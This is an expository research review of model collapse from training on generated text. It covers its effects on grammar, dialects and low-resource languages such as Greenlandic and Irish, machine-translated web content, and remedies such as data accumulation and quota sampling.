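In GPT-2, connectives such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled, hedges such as "perhaps" grew by 44%, and dashes by 29%. Question marks fell by 92%, passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%. Liu's explanation is that a model has to get every grammatical step right. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a feature of depth *d* succeeds with probability

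p^d

Suppose *p* is 0.95 and the loss repeats in every generation. After ten generations, 60% of features at depth 1 would remain, 36% at depth 2 and 21% at depth 3.

Across all five models, the speed of a feature's decline had a rank correlation of 0.54 with its depth and 0.23 with its frequency. When Liu trained GPT-2 on fresh human text in every generation, the correlation with depth was only 0.04, which suggests that generated text caused the pattern. But in GPT-2 alone, the main result could be due to chance, and three shorter repeats gave correlations of only 0.09 to 0.18. In the largest model, Pythia-2.8B, features with a depth of 0 grew by 345% on average while those with a depth of 2 or 3 hardly changed, so Liu's claim that deep syntax "dies" describes GPT-2 better than it describes this model.

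The two papers seem to disagree about passives. Guo and colleagues found them among the most durable constructions, but passives lost half their frequency in two of Liu's models. Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. A construction that "survives" until generation 9 in Guo's study has lost at least half its diversity by generation 10, which is not far from Liu's figures. Liu's detector also finds only about 31% of passives.

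The results differ more seriously on irregular verbs. In GPT-2, irregular past tenses fell by 52% and regular ones grew by 80%, but in Pythia-1.4B, irregular past tenses grew by 18%. Liu counts all irregular past tenses in the text, so the count can change because a model writes about different things, even if no verb changes its form.

Some of the changes in GPT-2 look more like a change of genre than a loss of grammar. All the prompts were the beginnings of statements, and by generation 10 the text read like a vague essay, full of phrases such as "some argue that". Exclamation marks have a depth of 0, so on Liu's theory they should have become more common, but they fell by 99%. Liu suggests that they were too rare at the start to increase. But hedges increased even though they were hardly more common, at 1.16 per thousand tokens against 1.03 for exclamation marks.

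People often write dialect in messages, posts and dialogue. If training data drifted towards essays, dialect forms could disappear along with those genres, even if a model never replaced a dialect word with a standard one.

The usual measures of variety can miss these losses. A text can avoid repeating words within a hundred-word passage and still draw on a much smaller vocabulary overall. In Liu's experiment, the number of different words per hundred rose from 89 to 98, though this may partly reflect a setting that penalised repetition. Sentences also contained more clauses, mainly because they were longer. In earlier experiments in English, *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2024) found that diversity fell with each round of training on generated text, especially in creative tasks.

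### From chinna to kinna

*The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (Zaghouani, 2026) introduces the term "prestige drift" for the gradual replacement of dialect forms with those of the prestige variety as models repeatedly process a text. In Arabic, the prestige variety is Modern Standard Arabic, which people use in formal writing, but they speak regional dialects in everyday life. A model helping to write Tunisian Arabic might replace *besh*, which marks the future, with the standard *sawfa*. Zaghouani expects grammatical words, verb forms and words that organise a conversation to be most at risk.

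Many of these are among the most common words in a dialect, so being common within the dialect may not protect a form. Its survival probably depends more on how often the standard alternative appears in the same position in the model's training data.

Dialect spellings can disappear even faster. Some writers of Gulf Arabic spell a word *chinna* because they pronounce its first consonant like the "ch" in "church". CODA, a spelling convention for Arabic dialects, changes this to *kinna*. If 60 writers in a collection use *chinna* and 40 use *kinna*, all 100 examples read *kinna* after conversion. No rule can restore the original spellings, because changing every *kinna* back to *chinna* would also change the 40 that were originally *kinna*.

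The collection loses nothing if the developer keeps the original text and a record of the changes. But a model trained only on the converted text has no examples of *chinna* to learn from, even though most of the writers used it. A spelling rule can therefore remove even the majority form in one step, whereas sampling mainly threatens rare forms.

A model may replace a form only some of the time. If it replaced a fifth of the remaining examples of *chinna* each time it processed the collection, about a third of the original examples would be left after five passes. These figures are only illustrative, as Zaghouani reports no experiment and does not estimate how fast such drift occurs.

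### What one step does to a dialect

The available experiments on dialects cover a single step from human text to model output. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) had models from Google and OpenAI write the next turn in conversations. An automatic classifier found at least one of five features of the dialect in 14% of human turns and 5.0% to 7.5% of the models' turns. "Is" or "are" was omitted in 6% of human turns and 2% to 3% of the models' turns.

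With only 100 human turns, the human rates for individual features depend on a handful of examples, too few to rank the features by how much they declined. Habitual "be", as in "he be working", was almost absent from both sets, so the test could not detect its loss. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three other models on seven features and also found that the models tended to underuse them.

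*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) provides the strongest evidence about which features prompt a switch to standard English. The researchers had a Gemini model rewrite 17,479 tweets from the dialect into standard English. They then split the tweets and tested whether six other models, given the first half, favoured the dialect or the standard version of the second. For example, after "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". The preference for standard English was strongest after tweets with multiple negation, such as "ain't nobody".

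The standard versions came from a model and the dialect versions from people. Machine-written text tends to be easy for models to predict, so the test may exaggerate the preference for standard English. The comparison between features is more reliable, because this problem affects all of them. Even so, a feature that prompts a switch to standard English will not necessarily disappear first.

The drift can also affect a prestigious variety such as British English. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested a classifier that identifies authors' language backgrounds from scientific abstracts. After a language model had rewritten the abstracts, the classifier recognised as few as 11% of the British ones, but more of the American ones than before. Models may therefore drift towards the most common variety in their training data rather than the most prestigious one.

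Regularisation can also favour a dialect form that drift towards the standard would remove. Some speakers of African American English say "we was" as well as "I was", which is more regular than the standard "we were". The experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest that repeated training should favour the regular pattern, but in the conversation study the models used "is" and "was" in this way at most half as often as people did. In that single step, drift towards the standard seems to have had the stronger effect. A chain of models might behave differently, especially if it began with text written mostly in the dialect.

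### How people renew a language

Losing irregular forms is a normal part of language change. German speakers have largely replaced *buk* ("baked") with *backte*, which Guo and colleagues give as an example of regularisation. They also compared the models with published data on how people regularise language. In both, rarer forms were more likely to be regularised, and the relationship between frequency and regularisation had a similar slope.

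Regularisation can help learners too. Someone who knows the rule for "-ed" can form the past tense of a new verb without having heard it. Vanmassenhove accepts that people simplify language as they pass it on, and considers this useful because it produces patterns speakers can use to build new expressions. Languages with many speakers tend to have simpler word structure than languages with few, so a language with fewer forms is not necessarily poorer.

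Vanmassenhove argues that human communities replace much of what they lose by inventing words for new things and using language to show which group they belong to. A study of more than five million digitised books estimated that English gained about 8,500 words a year and that its vocabulary had grown by more than 70% in 50 years. Later research found that this growth largely reflected the increasing amount of text, though new words kept appearing. A model, by contrast, has no need of its own to innovate or to set itself apart from others.

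Differences between people also protect variety. Vanmassenhove points out that biases vary from person to person, whereas a model spreads the dominant biases in its training data. A thousand writers who each regularise a few verbs will probably choose different ones, so most irregular forms will survive somewhere, but if they all use the same model, they may all lose the same forms.

This is a good reason to expect models to reduce variety when they learn mainly from each other, but the effect is less certain when people remain involved. People choose what to ask for, correct the results and decide what to publish, so they can put dialect forms back. Vanmassenhove cites experiments in which people and language models developed artificial languages. The languages models developed alone were less varied than those people developed, but the difference was smaller when people and models worked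 together.

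## Is generated text already displacing human text in small languages?

Small languages have few people who can restore lost forms, so it matters how much of their text machines already produce. Generated text can make models worse in such a language only if it makes up a large share of the text online, it is faulty or less varied than human writing, and developers train on it. There is good evidence of large amounts of machine translation and of errors in it. Outsiders know less about how much of it developers use, and nobody has shown that released models are worse than they would have been without it. Their published scores in low-resource languages have mostly risen.

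### Machine translation before ChatGPT

The best evidence on how much text is machine-generated concerns translation software older than today's language models. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) starts from ccMatrix, a collection of sentence pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Other researchers had built ccMatrix using LASER, a program that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers. They paired sentences in different languages whose numbers were close.

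Thompson and colleagues joined these pairs into larger groups. If one pair contains "hello" and "hola" and another contains "hello" and "olá", all three sentences go into one group. This produced 2.2 billion groups with 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

The number of languages in a group is a clue to whether people or software translated it. Few people would pay translators to put a minor web page into eight languages, but software can do it for almost nothing. The table compares sentences from groups of different sizes. An automatic system estimated translation quality, and professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic.

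| Languages in the group | Translation quality | Length of English sentences (characters) | Share about "conversation and opinion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.5 | 104 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 72.7 | 86 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 70.4 | 71 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 68.3 | 60 | 40.1% |

Thompson and colleagues took the lower quality of the large groups as a sign of machine translation. They also searched the web for 100 of the "conversation and opinion" sentences from these groups. Most came from articles that needed little expertise to write, such as one offering six tips for new boat owners. The English showed no signs of translation, so somebody had probably written the articles in English for advertising revenue and then machine-translated them into many languages. Such text brings a small language a narrow range of topics as well as translation errors.

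Sentences in the ten languages with the most data appeared in an average of 4.0 languages, compared with 8.6 for sentences in the ten languages with the least. Thompson and colleagues concluded that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web content in lower-resource languages.

They could not calculate that fraction for the smallest languages, because the total number of sentences was available only for the 54 largest of the 90. About 9% of English sentences and 18% of French ones had at least one translation. The quality scores come from translations between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. Humans have also translated some texts, such as the Bible, into many languages, and these translations may make up much of what is online in a small language. Common Crawl finds pages by following links, including links from a page to its own translations, so it may collect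 too many translated pages.

The conclusion is still probably right for many of these languages. ParaCrawl is another collection of translated text, and its team told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules for recognising translation plug-ins removed most of the text they had gathered in low-resource languages that popular machine translators supported. Other languages would have escaped this until a machine translator supported them.

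### Newer estimates

The web pages behind ccMatrix date from 2017 to 2020, so they contain almost nothing from modern language models. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl archives between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that by the end of that period, language models had written or edited text on about 24% of pages. The figure was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages only in other languages. In February 2023, these two shares were less than one percentage point apart.

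The lower figure is still compatible with the prediction by Jarvis and colleagues that small languages will reach a high share of generated text sooner. It combines all languages except English, and large ones such as German and Japanese presumably supply most of the pages. If a language accounted for one in 10,000 of those pages and its generated share rose from 17% to 80%, the combined figure would increase by less than 0.01 percentage points.

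The method is also less reliable for small languages. Visokay and colleagues used two detectors on English pages but only one on pages in other languages, because the second detected only 15% of machine text in a multilingual test. They used a test set with nine languages to correct for the machine text that the first detector misses, but those results are little evidence of how well it works in Greenlandic.

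They estimated false alarms using pages archived before 2022, assuming that language models had written very little of that text. But older machine translation was already common in some languages by then. If the detector flags it, the correction counts it as human writing flagged by mistake. This fits the aim of counting only text from language models, but it means the 17% may leave out much of the machine translation that Thompson and colleagues found.

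One result does suggest that generated text is more common in small languages. It appeared on 27.5% of pages from the sites with the fewest important links to them, compared with 11.6% for the best-connected sites. Sites in small languages probably belong mostly to the first group, although Visokay and colleagues did not examine this. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted whole sites and found that at least 20.9% of those archived between January and July 2026 consisted mostly of machine-generated text, but it did not break this figure down by language either.

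*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 889 Wikipedia articles for signs that a bot or the site's ContentTranslation tool had created them, or that bots had made most of the recent edits. It flagged 44 of 106 Swahili articles (41.5%), 15% of Hindi articles and 13% of Vietnamese articles. It flagged 7% or less in most European editions.

These percentages don't measure how much of the text is machine-written. Someone who uses the translation tool may correct every sentence, and a bot may only repair links, but the check would miss an article that a person pasted in from a chatbot. The articles covered a chosen set of concepts, so they may not be typical of each edition. Still, the difference between Swahili and the European languages is large and in the expected direction.

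None of these studies shows that people write less in small languages because machines write more. The share of generated text can rise even if the amount of human text stays the same, so "displacing" is accurate here only in the sense that human text makes up a smaller share of the total.

### Errors and the people who could catch them

Wikimedia's language committee closed the Greenlandic Wikipedia in September 2025. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* reports that by then most articles were short or unintelligible, and a single active administrator with academic expertise in Greenlandic had to find and delete the machine-generated text. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, which draws on 2025 reporting by MIT Technology Review, much of the edition came from people who did not speak Greenlandic and so could not recognise the translation tools' mistakes.

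The committee decided that any remaining articles should move to the Incubator, a Wikimedia site for editions that are not ready to stand alone. This should make the text less prominent, but it does not remove the copies developers have already downloaded.

Larger Wikipedia editions have similar errors but far more people to notice them. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes a dispute in early 2026 over the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles using language models. One job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week. The association's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, said there was no fixed quota.

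Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, checked the first few translations on a list. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family cited a book page that didn't mention the family, and an article about the 1879 French Senate election had new paragraphs based on unrelated sources. These errors are harder to spot than the Greenlandic ones because the sentences read well.

The editors did not ban the association's translators but agreed to block any who receive four justified warnings within six months and then make the same kind of error again. Editors may then delete a blocked translator's work unless someone else takes responsibility for it. Zimmermann said the association already required translators to check their work against the sources and was adding a second language model to compare each draft with the original.

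In March 2026, editors also adopted a broader rule against putting text from language models into articles. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). Editors may still translate with AI, but they must know the foreign language well enough to confirm that the translation is correct, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. On the Greenlandic Wikipedia, however, the problem was that contributors did not know the language they were translating into. Even a well-chosen rule would have had little effect there, because there was only one administrator to enforce it.

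Errors can also be hard to spot because they follow the rules of the language. In *Synthetic Fluency*, Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2025) had two versions of ChatGPT translate two technology articles and a TED talk into Irish, then looked for nouns and verbs that do not exist. The larger model produced 21 (0.86 per 1,000 tokens), and the smaller "Mini" version produced 52 (2.14 per 1,000 tokens).

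Four of the larger model's six invented verbs had correct Irish grammar. For "we sequenced", it turned the noun *sraith* ("series") into *shraitheamar*, with the right ending for "we" and the change to the first consonant that the past tense requires. For "tends to", which has no single-word equivalent in Irish, it added an Irish ending to the English verb to make *tendeann*.

The rates would be lower in ordinary text. A pilot test on general news articles produced no invented words, so Castilho and colleagues chose technical texts. When a model left a word in English, they asked it to translate that word, which may have encouraged it to invent one. The models are also old now, and newer ones may invent fewer words.

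Generated text could still plausibly do lasting damage to technical vocabulary. If Irish writers seldom discuss gene sequencing online, there may be few genuine examples to outweigh an invented term, and a later model could learn it as the normal word. This would not always be a loss, since Irish has long adapted English words. A dictionary from 1959 translates "zoo" as *gairdín ainmhithe* ("garden of animals"), while one from 1977 gives *zú*. But speakers chose to use *zú*, whereas a model could spread *tendeann* without any Irish speaker having used it.

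### From the web into training data

Developers seldom publish how much text they use in each language or where it came from, so the third step is mostly inferred. Many training collections begin with Common Crawl. Developers also tend to repeat sources they consider good, such as Wikipedia, several times in the training data. If they repeat every language edition of Wikipedia, they also repeat the nonsensical articles in the small editions.

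*How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) applied a filter designed for messy web text to every Wikipedia edition except the English one. The filter removed a large percentage of the text. Bots had written much of what was removed, and the rest included passages in the wrong language or script and near-identical articles made from templates. A developer who assumes Wikipedia is clean and skips this filtering will train on all of it.

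The programs that collect text can make the problem worse. Thompson and colleagues found that LASER, which measures how closely a translation matches the original, scored machine translations about 3 percentage points higher than human ones. A collection that keeps the closest matches will therefore tend to favour machine translation. Programs that identify a text's language also make more mistakes with low-resource languages.

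The most direct evidence that generated text reaches training data comes from a 2011 paper, *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, by Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues. Google was already collecting translated documents from the web to train its translation system, and the researchers searched the source code of these pages for plug-ins that translate a site automatically. Pages with these plug-ins supplied 50.6% of the material pairing Tagalog with English, 44.5% for Hindi and 41.9% for Galician, the three highest figures.

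These are shares of translated text, not of all Tagalog text online. They are minimum estimates, because a plug-in check can't find translations that were copied and pasted. The problem was not limited to languages with few speakers, since it also affected Hindi, which has hundreds of millions.

Venugopal and colleagues worried that a system trained on its own translations would reinforce its earlier mistakes, so they proposed a way to recognise those translations. A translation system usually generates many versions of a sentence, some almost equally good. A secret formula, called a hash function, turns each version into a random-looking string of ones and zeros, and the system tends to choose a good version with more ones than zeros.

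In ordinary text, about half the digits should be ones. If a document has *n* digits and *x* of them are ones, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is

P(X ≥ x) = Σ C(n, i) · (1/2)ⁿ

where the sum runs from *i* = *x* to *n*, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* digits out of *n*. For 55 ones out of 100, this is about 18%, which proves nothing. For 550 out of 1,000 it is less than 0.1%, so the document almost certainly came from the system. To make the mark survive small edits, Venugopal and colleagues applied the formula to every run of three to five words instead of to whole sentences.

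Taori and Hashimoto later wrote that Google's researchers had started watermarking for this reason. The method only identifies a company's own output, though. Google could use it to leave out its own Tagalog translations, but not those of another service that uses no watermark or keeps its formula secret.

Some developers today probably filter much more carefully than this. But what they remove from English is weak evidence of what they remove from a small language, because detectors built for English may be nearly useless there, as Ozaman's Kazakh tests showed.

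### Rising scores

If generated text were already doing severe damage, successive models should score worse in low-resource languages. In published comparisons, they usually score better.

*AfriScience-MT* (2026) tested older and newer GPT and Gemini models on translating scientific text between English and six African languages. One of its measures, chrF, counts the sequences of letters that a translation shares with a human one. Another, COMET, is a model trained to predict how people would rate the translation. On single sentences, Gemini 3.1 averaged 55.0 on chrF and 68.0 on COMET, up from 49.7 and 65.9 for Gemini 1.5. On whole documents, the newer GPT and Gemini models scored 13 to 16 COMET points higher than the older ones.

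*AfriSUD* (2026) tested models on grammatical analysis. For each word in a sentence, a model had to identify the word it depends on. In "Maria opened the door", for example, "door" depends on "opened". The table shows the percentage of correct answers from models given one worked example.

| Language | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Efik | 40.7 | 39.9 |
| Hausa | 33.9 | 45.2 |
| Kinyarwanda | 51.0 | 53.8 |
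| Nigerian Pidgin | 43.5 | 56.9 |
| Nyankole | 53.1 | 74.7 |
| Swahili | 59.4 | 74.6 |
| Wolof | 34.0 | 51.3 |
| Xhosa | 52.1 | 50.7 |
| Yoruba | 41.6 | 59.3 |

The average rose by about 10 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher still, at about 70%. The small declines in Efik and Xhosa may well be chance, but they show that an average can rise a good deal while some languages gain nothing.

These results are evidence against the idea that models are already collapsing in low-resource languages in general. But they only cover languages that someone has built a test for, and most of these have millions of speakers. No comparable series of scores seems to exist for Greenlandic.

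They also don't show that generated text is harmless, because other changes companies make between releases could outweigh the damage from bad text. For example, if a model's score rises from 50 to 55 but would have reached 58 with cleaner data, the bad text lowered the score by 3 points, but observers see only the 5-point improvement.

Rare forms could also disappear without much effect on a score. A verb form that occurs once in every 10,000 words will appear about five times in a 50,000-word test. If a model gets all five wrong, that is 0.01% of the words. The effect on the score may be even smaller, because chrF gives partial credit for an invented word that shares most of its letters with the right one. Some automatic measures also favor machine translation, as LASER does. COMET may not, because it is trained on human ratings, but such measures are less reliable on kinds of text that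 differ from their training data.

Many tests also check whether a model understands a language, while the text that ends up online depends on how well it writes. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compared several models on seven tasks in 14 African languages. Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Translating into African languages was notably harder. A model can therefore score well on comprehension tests in a language it still writes badly.

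*How Good is Your Wikipedia?* comes closest to testing the last step. It compares models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same Wikipedia editions. The models trained on filtered articles largely matched or outperformed the others despite having less training text, and the gains were largest for the lowest-quality editions. This suggests that faulty text holds models back in the languages that have the most of it. But the filter removed template articles and text in the wrong language as well as machine-written text, so the comparison can't show how much of the harm came from the machine-written part. It also covers only one round of training, with no later models trained on the first models' output.

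## Can human data or carefully made synthetic data prevent the loss?

Developers can avoid the most dramatic failures by keeping the original human text in every training set, and they can partly make up for a shortage of human text with text from a stronger model. It is less clear that either remedy protects rare forms. The first also requires a clean stock of human text, and the second requires a model that already writes the language well. Small communities often lack these resources.

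### Adding instead of replacing

The main evidence for optimism comes from *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), in which Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained chains of small language models on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. They trained each new model from scratch, either on only the previous model's stories (replacement) or on all the stories so far (accumulation).

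The table shows perplexity on original stories held back for testing, converted from the losses in the paper.

| Model and setting | Generation 0 | Generation 3, accumulation | Generation 3, replacement | Generation 9, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (9 million parameters) | 6.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| The same, temperature 0.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 337 | about 19,000 |
| The same, a fifth of the stories | 12.9 | 9.8 | 24.8 | 41.3 |
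| The same fifth, three passes over the data | 7.3 | 6.5 | 13.7 | – |
| Llama 2 (126 million parameters) | 5.5 | 4.9 | 9.3 | – |

Accumulation lowered perplexity in every setting. It also gives later models more text to train on, so the researchers tested replacement with a generated dataset that grew at the same rate. Perplexity still rose from 6.2 to 8.8 by generation 3, so the original stories made a difference, not just the amount of text.

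The generated stories were still less useful than the originals. With a fifth of the original stories, adding three generated batches lowered perplexity from 12.9 to 9.8. Training on those same stories three times lowered it to 7.3, with less training overall. A community with little text might do better to reuse the text it has than to generate more, at least until the repetition does harm.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, found the same contrast when they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, of up to 27 billion parameters, on English prompts and answers. They also tested a compromise for developers who lack the computing power to train on an ever-growing dataset. The developer keeps all the data but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size. Error rose faster than under accumulation but more slowly than under replacement, and it usually levelled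 off.

If every batch is the same size, a given original example has only a 10% chance of being in the sample by generation 9, so a word that occurs in one sentence would probably be left out. But a small language's body of human text is so small that a developer could include all of it in every sample.

### Why the error stays bounded

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved their result for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of *d* inputs. The generation 0 model learns the weights from *T* examples whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². It then generates new answers, with fresh noise, for the next model to learn from. Counting the generation 0 model as the first, the expected error of the *n*th model under replacement is

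σ²d / (T − d − 1) · n

and under accumulation it is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When each new batch of generated data replaces the old data, the previous model's error carries over in full and each round of training adds a fixed amount of new error. When the batches accumulate instead, the *i*th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the training set when it is added, so its noise shifts the weights by 1/*i* as much. The error is squared, so the batch adds 1/*i*² as much error as the first batch did. These additions shrink so quickly that their total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the error from the first batch.

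| Error as a multiple of the first model's | 10 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 10 | 100 |
| Replacement with growing batches | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Accumulation | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Accumulating data therefore limits the increase in error to 64% in this setup, but adding generated data never produces a better model than the first. Ten batches of human data would have cut the error to roughly a tenth of the first model's.

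The limit is also a multiple of the starting error, which is higher when data are scarce. With 50 inputs and a noise variance of 1, the error can rise from 0.05 to 0.09 if each batch has 1,000 examples, and from 1.0 to 1.7 if each has 100. The percentage increase is the same in both cases, but the error grows much more in absolute terms with the smaller batches.

### What accumulation does for rare items

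The theorem is about average error. Schaeffer and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, other kinds of collapse, including the loss of the tail, had not been linked to assumptions about what happens to older data.

The sampling argument suggests that accumulation should help a lot. A word in the original text stays in the training set as long as that text is kept. Its share of the data can still drift, but each new batch is a smaller fraction of the total and so changes the share less. With batches of 10,000 items, an item with a 0.1% share has a typical error of 32% of that share after one round of replacement, and the error grows with every further round. Under accumulation, the typical error never exceeds about 25% of the share, however many rounds follow.

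Sharpening is harder to stop than random error, which partly cancels out, because it reduces a small group's share in every generation. In the stylised calculation with a temperature of 0.8, a group with 10% of the data fell to 1.4% in three generations of replacement. Under accumulation it would fall to 6.1% in three generations and 3.7% in ten. It would keep falling after that, because the bias adds up even when each new batch is a smaller part of the whole.

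There is some evidence of this kind of loss in images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained chains of variational autoencoders on CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs that Wyllie and colleagues used in the experiments where men disappeared. With accumulation, the generators still produced both men and women, but they no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. When given a real photograph of someone with glasses or a hat, the model could still reproduce it.

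Average error may not reveal such a loss. In the TinyStories experiment, perplexity improved under accumulation even when the stories were generated at a temperature of 0.3, which must have made them less varied than the originals.

### Plentiful data and scarce data

Schaeffer, a co-author of both accumulation studies, and colleagues conclude from this literature that catastrophic collapse is unlikely, because companies keep their human data after training a model and are getting better at filtering what they collect. But the researchers predict that some of the tail will be lost, often at the expense of subgroups, and say it is unclear how much or how quickly.

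Jarvis and colleagues largely accept this forecast. Their objection is that the reassuring part, such as the estimate that collapse is trillions of models away, assumes abundant human data. That estimate rests on a formula for repeated sampling, in which the expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to

D · H

where *D* is the number of samples per generation and *H* is the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. Schaeffer and colleagues put in about a quadrillion tokens, an estimate of all public text. A small language has perhaps a million.

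By this formula, though, even a million tokens would last for about a million generations. The small language is therefore also safe from total collapse, in which only one word is left. But a language could lose most of its rare vocabulary long before then. A word that occurs once in the original text probably won't survive ten generations of replacement, so the formula doesn't show that large languages are safe from this loss either.

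Jarvis and colleagues have a better argument about timing. They expect the cultural harm to come in the intermediate generations of models, which still write well enough to influence people but have already lost part of what a community says. Once models write gibberish, fewer people will pick up language from them.

Accumulating data also preserves bad text along with good. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading companies already hold large collections of human writing, so they needn't do anything more to preserve it. This is reassuring for English, but some of the stored Greenlandic articles treated as original came from machine translators, so keeping them doesn't preserve human writing.

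### How much generated text is too much

Some theoretical results sound more alarming than the accumulation studies. *Context Collapse* summarises work on "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Jarvis and colleagues give a figure of around 1%. These results are compatible with the accumulation studies, because error can stay bounded without getting smaller.

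Suppose speakers use a certain verb form half the time, a model uses it 40% of the time, and the model wrote a tenth of the text. Estimates of the form's frequency from this mixture will average 49%, however much text is collected. With 100 examples, the typical sampling error is 5 percentage points, so the 1-point error from the generated text hardly matters. With a million examples, the sampling error is 0.05 points, so nearly all of the error comes from the generated text.

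The same reasoning suggests that generated text helps most when human text is scarce. Kazdan and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B on mixtures of human and generated answers. With 1,024 human answers or fewer, adding some generated answers improved the model's predictions of human text, and the best number to add was about 1,024. With more than 1,024 human answers, adding generated ones almost always made the model worse. Some datasets of only human answers beat mixtures that contained ten times as many human answers.

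They also asked whether the number of human examples or their proportion matters more. Both had a statistically significant effect, but the number alone explained 59% of the variation in test loss, while the proportion alone explained 34%. For a small language, a high proportion of human text does not make up for having very little of it.

The threshold of 1,024 probably doesn't apply to other tasks, since it comes from one small model and one English dataset. The experiment may also overstate how useful generated text is, because the model that wrote the synthetic answers had apparently been fine-tuned on the full dataset of about 12,000 human examples. Its answers could include information from examples that the smallest mixtures left out, and a community with only 128 examples would not have a model trained on such a full dataset.

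The evidence is less favourable for pretraining, where models learn from very large collections of general text. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues found that language models pretrained on a higher proportion of synthetic data tended to perform worse.

One proposal is to edit parts of existing data instead of generating whole texts, which keeps most of the human wording. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the proof that this prevents collapse assumes the number of edits shrinks by a fixed percentage each generation, whereas in the GPT-2 experiment it fell only slightly. If the number does shrink that fast, the total number of edits is limited and each generation trains mostly on human data anyway. Even a few edits could do a lot of damage to a dialect if they change the words that distinguish it from the standard language.

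### Learning from a stronger model

For small languages, developers often have a strong multilingual model write or translate examples, then use these once to train a smaller system. *Synthetic Data Distorts Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes translation for languages with relatively few speakers as a typical use.

A stronger model may have trained on dictionaries, news and related languages that the smaller model has not, so it may supply words that the smaller model's data lacks. In a closed loop, by contrast, the generator has learned only from the data that the next model already has, or from its own predecessors. Its output can fill gaps between examples, but it can't supply a word that the data never contained. The stronger model's mistakes also enter the data only once, so they don't compound over repeated rounds.

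In experiments with the TinyStories dataset, generated text was good training data when it came from a much more capable model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the original stories, and models with fewer than 10 million parameters can learn from them to write simple but coherent English. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of models of this size, each only on stories from the previous one, the writing deteriorated within a few generations.

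When developers train a translation system on machine-made text, it matters whether that text is the input or the output. Suppose a developer wants to translate from Danish into Greenlandic and has Greenlandic sentences without translations. In a technique called back-translation, a model translates those sentences into Danish, and the developer trains the new system with the machine-made Danish as input and the human Greenlandic as output. The system may learn from some odd Danish, but people wrote all the Greenlandic it learns to produce. If the model translates Danish sentences into Greenlandic instead, the system learns to imitate machine-made Greenlandic.

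In smaller languages, how well generated text performs depends on what researchers compare it with. In *BhashaKritika*, it performed about as well as repeated web text, but in Welsh it did much worse than human examples. Generated text may therefore be better than no new text but still a poor substitute for new human text.

The stronger model also has to work well in the language. Its advantage is likely to be large in Hindi or Swahili and small in Greenlandic, where it was trained on little text, some of it machine-made. One round of augmentation becomes part of a loop if somebody publishes the examples without labelling them as synthetic and the next strong model trains on them.

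### Filling quotas

Wyllie and colleagues tried to protect groups by controlling the makeup of each training batch. They based their method, STAR, on "algorithmic reparation", a proposal to use models to redress past discrimination instead of merely treating everyone alike. STAR sorts examples by group and label and tries to represent each combination equally in the batch.

To fill a batch of *b* examples, STAR draws a pool of *b* + *r*, where the extra *r* is the resampling budget. Classifiers label the pool. STAR then takes examples from each combination until it reaches that combination's quota or runs out of examples, and fills any remaining places at random from the rest of the pool. The budget was 25% of the batch size in most experiments and 33% for ColoredSVHN.

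In ColoredMNIST, the four combinations of colour and class start at 35%, 15%, 15% and 35%. For a batch of 100, the quota for each is 25. The pool of 125 contains about 44 examples of each larger combination and 19 of each smaller one. STAR takes 25, 19, 19 and 25, then fills the last 12 places from the larger combinations, so the final batch has about 31, 19, 19 and 31.

One round thus raises a small combination's share by at most a quarter, here from 15% to 19%. These gains can compound over generations if each new generator learns from the more balanced batches. A combination that starts at 1% would need about 15 generations to reach 25%, even if nothing reduced its share along the way.

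When only the labels drifted, applying STAR to the classifiers reduced unfairness on ColoredMNIST, ColoredSVHN and CelebA. The two fairness measures sometimes gave conflicting results. On ColoredMNIST, demographic parity kept improving, but the equalised odds difference began to rise after generation 15. Equal quotas give some red digits a beneficial label that they do not have in the original data, and these count as errors under equalised odds. Whether they are errors depends on whether the original labels were fair, which proponents of algorithmic reparation question.

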